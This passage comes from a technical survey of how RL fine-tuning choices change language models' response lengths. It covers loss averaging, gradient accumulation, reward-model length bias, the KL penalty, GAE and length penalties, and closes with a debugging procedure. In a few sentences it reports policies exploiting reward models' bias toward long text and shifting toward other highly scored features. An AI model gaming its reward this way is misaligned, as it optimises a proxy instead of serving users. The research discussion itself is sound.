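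This result seems to conflict with EviRover's argument that the token mean should be avoided because response lengths vary. Huang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. They find that the token mean is preferable when lengths vary widely, because the per-response mean then suppresses long responses too much. The per-response mean is preferable when correct and wrong responses differ greatly in length, because the token mean then gives one group too much weight. Agents whose failed attempts run long would fall into the second case.

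Their own experiments trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and automatically checked answers. The table gives the average accuracy they report over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, in percent, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | Token mean | Per-response mean | Balanced Aggregation |
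|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 36.0 / 33.6 | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.5 / 44.8 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.1 / 31.7 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The token mean had a higher peak score than the per-response mean in three of the four settings, but a lower final score in three. That pattern fits the reports of instability late in training. Balanced Aggregation had the highest final score in three settings. Many of the differences are about a point, and the table has no error margins, so only the larger gaps at the end of the Qwen3-1.7B runs are much evidence of a difference between the methods.

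These comparisons all used rewards from automatic checks, and all except VAPO's ablation, which used PPO, used GRPO or similar methods. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, which makes the effect of length as large as it can be. PPO with a good value model should be less sensitive to long failures. Learned preference rewards don't divide responses into correct and wrong, and reward models often score longer answers higher, so the long responses in a batch may well have the positive advantages. The token mean would then give too much weight to raising probabilities relative to lowering them.

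### How splitting a batch changes the rule

A batch is often too large for a device's memory, so the software splits it into microbatches, computes a gradient for each, and sums the gradients before updating the weights. Lambert warns that this technique, called gradient accumulation, can reverse the balance between short and long responses.

The problem arises when the software applies the aggregation rule to each microbatch separately and then averages the results. Suppose it uses the token mean, and the responses of 10 and 100 tokens are in different microbatches. Each token of the short response gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05, and each token of the long one gets 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005. These are the same weights as in the per-response mean, and the two rules always match when each microbatch contains one response, even though the loss code is unchanged.

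Conversely, splitting a batch into microbatches can turn the per-response mean into the token mean. To use memory evenly, some software fills each microbatch with about the same number of tokens. Suppose one microbatch holds a single response of 100 tokens and another holds ten responses of 10 tokens, and the software takes the per-response mean within each microbatch, then averages the two results. Every token in the first microbatch gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005, and every token in the second gets 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.005, which is the token mean. The per-response mean over the whole batch would have given each token in the short responses ten times the weight of each token in the long one.

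Grouping responses of similar length reduces padding but worsens the distortion of the token mean. Take two responses of 10 tokens and two of 100. If each microbatch contains one of each, every token gets the correct weight of 1/220. If the short responses share one microbatch and the long ones share the other, each token in a short response gets a weight of 1/40 and each token in a long one gets 1/400.

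Training on several devices has the same effect, because the software usually averages the devices' gradients. A run on eight devices can therefore average the loss differently from the same run on one device, and changing the microbatch size to fit a smaller GPU can change the training objective.

Fixing the denominator before splitting the batch solves this problem. For the token mean, the software counts the response tokens in the whole minibatch across all devices, divides every token loss by that total and adds the gradients without averaging them again. For the per-response mean, it divides each token loss by the length of its response and by the total number of responses. The sum and fixed-length rules need only the total number of responses and a constant, which must stay the same throughout training. Dividing by the padded length of the current microbatch, which is the length of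 its longest response, would make the weights depend again on how the software grouped the responses.

A simple test is to compute the gradient of one small batch with responses of very different lengths, first as a whole and then in parts. The two gradients should agree except for rounding error. He and colleagues add that when an attempt yields several samples, all of them should belong to the same weight update, because otherwise the policy changes between one part of the attempt and the next.

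### Defaults in open-source software

Liu and colleagues' survey describes TRL, verl and OpenRLHF as they were in March 2025. According to Huang and colleagues, verl's default in 2026 is the token mean. The two accounts of verl are compatible, because the library may have changed or may already have pooled the tokens of a batch in 2025, which also divides by a length that varies.

The survey is too old to show for certain what an installed version of TRL or OpenRLHF does, and a library can use different defaults for its PPO and GRPO trainers. The rule is usually visible in one line of the code. Lambert's example uses a function that multiplies the losses by the response mask, adds them up and divides by the sum of the mask. If the function does this separately for each response and the code then averages the results, the rule is the per-response mean. If it does this over the tokens of all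 responses together, the rule is the token mean. If the divisor is a constant instead, the rule is the fixed-length rule.

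## Other ways in which length enters the training objective

Besides how the loss is averaged, the reward model, the KL penalty, the value model and explicit length penalties can make responses longer or shorter, even when the loss weights every token equally.

### Reward models that prefer longer responses

If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, PPO raises its objective by making responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain came from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgments of long answers; Stack, which has upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which has dialogues with artificially generated preferences.

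They grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the average score rose within each group. Suppose 100-token responses score 0 and 200-token responses score 1, both before and after training. If the share of 200-token responses grows from 10% to 90%, the overall average rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the gain within each group is zero.

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of score gain within length groups |
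|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling the KL coefficient kept responses shorter and gave a share of 15%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the pre-PPO model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may favour long text, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the pre-PPO model gave even longer answers, and these won only 48% of comparisons.

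The best evidence about the cause comes from changing only the reward model. In the Stack data, the longer answer is the preferred one 60% of the time. After Singhal and colleagues removed this imbalance, the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened responses from 203 to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. Balancing worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 53%, close to chance.

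Longer responses can also be better. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries in their summarisation project by length relative to the human-written one, then compared win rates within each group. PPO had a higher win rate than the model from the first training stage at every relative length, so its gain didn't come from length alone. This doesn't contradict the WebGPT result, because the summaries were at most 53 tokens long and the win rates measured GPT-3.5's preference, not the reward model's score.

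The problem persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) write that policies exploit reward models' bias towards long text, which can make response length grow explosively. Their printed GRPO loss doesn't divide by response length, so if their software follows the formula, the per-response mean can't explain longer responses in their runs.

Researchers have also tried to correct the reward model for length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the training data by length and adds a term proportional to length to the reward model's loss, so that the score can reflect quality rather than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the reward model after training, and also targets preferences for many paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.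 *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length biases in every reward model tested, though not always towards longer text. It also finds that earlier corrections can overcorrect, leading a reward model to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

### The summed KL penalty

PPO charges each token for its log-ratio, so the total KL penalty grows with length. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token:

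| Response length | Summed log-ratio | Penalty on the sum | Penalty on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 200 tokens | 20 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Under the usual sum, the longer response needs a score 0.9 points higher to earn the same total reward.

The penalty is on drift, however, and a policy identical to the reference model pays nothing at any length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that maximises the objective:

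$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, two responses with the same score keep the relative probability they had in the reference model, whatever their lengths, so the summed penalty has no length bias. During training, a policy that has drifted from the reference model can still reduce its penalty by stopping earlier.

When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient $\beta$, the average length after PPO fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but hardly changed on the other two datasets. Even the WebGPT result doesn't isolate the effect of summing the KL penalty over tokens, because a higher $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to the reference model, which wrote short answers.

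Dividing the penalty by length changes the objective to

$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) averages the KL divergence over tokens in this way, although it measures divergence from a larger teacher model. With averaging, a 200-token response can have ten times the total divergence of a 20-token response and receive the same penalty.

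Averaging the log-ratio over tokens also creates an incentive to pad. Suppose a 20-token response has a summed log-ratio of 4 and $\beta$ is 1, so the penalty is 0.2. Adding 20 tokens to which the two models assign equal probability halves the penalty to 0.1, but would leave a summed penalty unchanged.

PPO's gradient doesn't fully match this objective. Continuing a response reduces the penalty on its earlier tokens, but PPO leaves earlier rewards out of a token's return, so the decision to continue gets no credit for the reduction.

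In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) attribute a collapse in response length to the KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four problems it never solved. All advantages were 0, so only the KL loss could change the policy, and they report outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses have lower KL penalties. This explanation is doubtful, because the policy presumably started as a copy of the reference model, with no penalty to reduce, and because GRPO's KL loss pulls the probability of EOS back towards its original value.

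### GAE and the decision to stop

Fatemi and colleagues also argue that PPO itself makes responses longer after negative rewards and shorter after positive ones when $\lambda$ is below 1. They assume a single final reward $r$ and no KL penalty in the reward. Let $\delta_T = r - V(s_T)$ be the value model's error at EOS, and let $\varepsilon_V$ be the largest change in predicted value between neighbouring prefixes. For long responses, the average loss is then proportional to

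$$-\frac{\delta_T}{T(1-\lambda)} \quad \text{with an error of at most about} \quad \frac{\varepsilon_V}{1-\lambda}$$

If $\delta_T$ is negative, a longer response has a lower loss, and they conclude that PPO favours it.

The argument has several weak points:

- The $1/T$ comes from the per-response mean. If the software sums the token losses, the main term is about $20\,\delta_T$ in size for any long response at $\lambda = 0.95$.
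- PPO follows the gradient of the loss and doesn't pick the response with the lowest loss. If all tokens share one advantage, the average loss is the same at every length, yet the per-response mean still biases the gradient.
- The main term is sure to exceed the error only if $\varepsilon_V$ is below $|\delta_T|/T$. For an error of 0.5 at EOS and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.00005, while a single decisive mistake can change the true value by almost 1.
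- The proof assumes that $\delta_T$ has the same sign as the reward. An accurate value model would learn to predict the reward of an unsolvable problem, and $\delta_T$ would be 0.

A similar effect can still occur without the $1/T$. Suppose the value model predicts −0.3 at every prefix, but the response will get a reward of −0.5 wherever it ends. At $\lambda = 0.95$, stopping now has an advantage of −0.2. Continuing for 100 more tokens has an advantage of −0.2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about −0.001, because each extra token multiplies the final error by $\lambda$. PPO therefore makes stopping less probable, although stopping doesn't lower the reward. At $\lambda = 1$, both choices have an advantage of −0.2, so on average PPO doesn't shift probability toward either.

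Whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the value model's error, not on the sign of the reward. If the value model predicted −0.7 instead, stopping would have an advantage of 0.2 and responses would get shorter. This matters for learned preference rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary. It may also help explain why response length collapsed in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where the value model's early predictions were too low.

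In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a model on four unsolvable problems with a constant reward of −0.5, and responses got longer as the loss fell. Since the reward never varied, neither a reward that favors long text nor better answers can explain the growth. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of $\lambda$ from the effect of averaging the loss.

They also trained on competition problems that the model could sometimes solve. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO has no $\lambda$, so there must be another cause. One possible cause is that correct answers were already shorter than wrong ones. On the MATH500 benchmark, the original model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so making correct answers more probable would shorten the average response. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same relation for GRPO, showing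 that it lengthens responses only when correct ones are longer than wrong ones. This result assumes that all tokens are weighted equally, because averaging the loss within each response adds a separate length bias.

### Explicit length penalties

Some projects reward shorter responses on purpose. *DAPO* adds this term to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - T}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480 \\[2pt] -1 & \text{if } T > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

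A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the length penalty. This gradual penalty replaces a sudden one at the length limit, which could penalize sound reasoning just for being cut off. Its effect depends on the scale of the other rewards, so *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty when correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, to keep the same balance between length and correctness.

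A length penalty changes the rewards themselves, whereas the averaging rule changes how strongly each sample counts. If all sampled responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO's advantages are 0, so no averaging rule can create a preference for short answers. A penalty that applies at these lengths makes the rewards differ, so shorter responses get positive advantages and longer ones get negative advantages. Even a tiny penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

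Li and colleagues argue that subtracting a length penalty lets the policy gain reward by being brief without solving the task. They multiply the reward by a factor instead:

$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, T/\bar{T}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average length of the responses to the same prompt. A wrong answer with reward 0 gains nothing from being short. With automatically checked mathematics, the method solved 44.0% of AIME 2024 problems using 8,760 tokens on average, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for GRPO. Penalising correct answers longer than 8,000 tokens reduced the average to 6,684 tokens but lowered accuracy to 34.8%.

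The multiplication requires rewards of at least 0. With $\alpha = 1$, a score of −2 becomes −1 for a response of average length and −0.67 for one twice as long, so the longer response gets the higher reward. Scores from a reward model therefore need to be shifted so that none are negative before they are multiplied.

Length penalties can have side effects. *DARTS* (2026) reports that a larger penalty lowered performance by 2 to 7% across tasks. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a learned reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They attribute this to the policy shifting toward other features that the reward model scored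 highly. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed provided enough evidence to rule out such a shift, and they recommend reporting changes in confidence and sycophancy along with length.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) combined a multiplicative penalty with a KL coefficient ten times as large. Responses on a Russian benchmark averaged 1,220 tokens instead of 2,010. Both settings changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

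### Finding the cause of a length drift

Before testing causes, it is worth checking that the length limit hasn't changed and that the loss still includes EOS. The training log should then record these quantities for each batch:

- average length, separately for responses that scored above and below the average for their prompt
- the share of responses without EOS
- the reward model's raw score, and its correlation with length among responses to the same prompt
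- the KL divergence, both summed over the response and per token
- the average advantage at EOS before whitening
- every explicit length term, separately from the score

The next step is to return to a checkpoint from just before the drift and start two runs that differ in one setting. Repeating each run with several random seeds helps separate a real effect from chance.

| Suspected cause | Typical sign in the log | Single change to test |
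|---|---|---|
| Loss average | low-scoring responses get longer, high-scoring ones don't | replace the per-response mean with the fixed-length rule |
| Reward model | score rises with length within a prompt | use a length-balanced reward model with the same spread of scores |
| Summed KL penalty | responses get shorter as KL per token rises | divide the penalty by response length and multiply by the average length at the checkpoint |
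| Value model with λ below 1 | average advantage at EOS is far from 0 | set the policy's λ to 1 |
| Explicit length term | the term accounts for much of the difference in reward | set it to 0 |

The explicit terms include the fixed score given to a response with no EOS token. A discount factor below 1 and reward whitening can also change response length, and each needs its own test.

If several causes of the length drift remain possible, a run with a constant score can narrow them down. In this run, every response gets the average score from the checkpoint, and explicit length terms are switched off. If the drift stops, it came from differences in score or from how the loss average weighted those differences. If it continues, setting $\beta$ to 0 tests whether the KL penalty is the cause, and setting $\lambda$ to 1 tests whether the value model's predictions are.

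Sometimes responses get longer because longer answers are better. Comparing responses of similar length from the old and new models, as Huang and colleagues did, shows whether quality improved for reasons other than length. To test whether the extra length itself helps, one can run the new model with a lower token limit and check its answers automatically or ask people to judge them.
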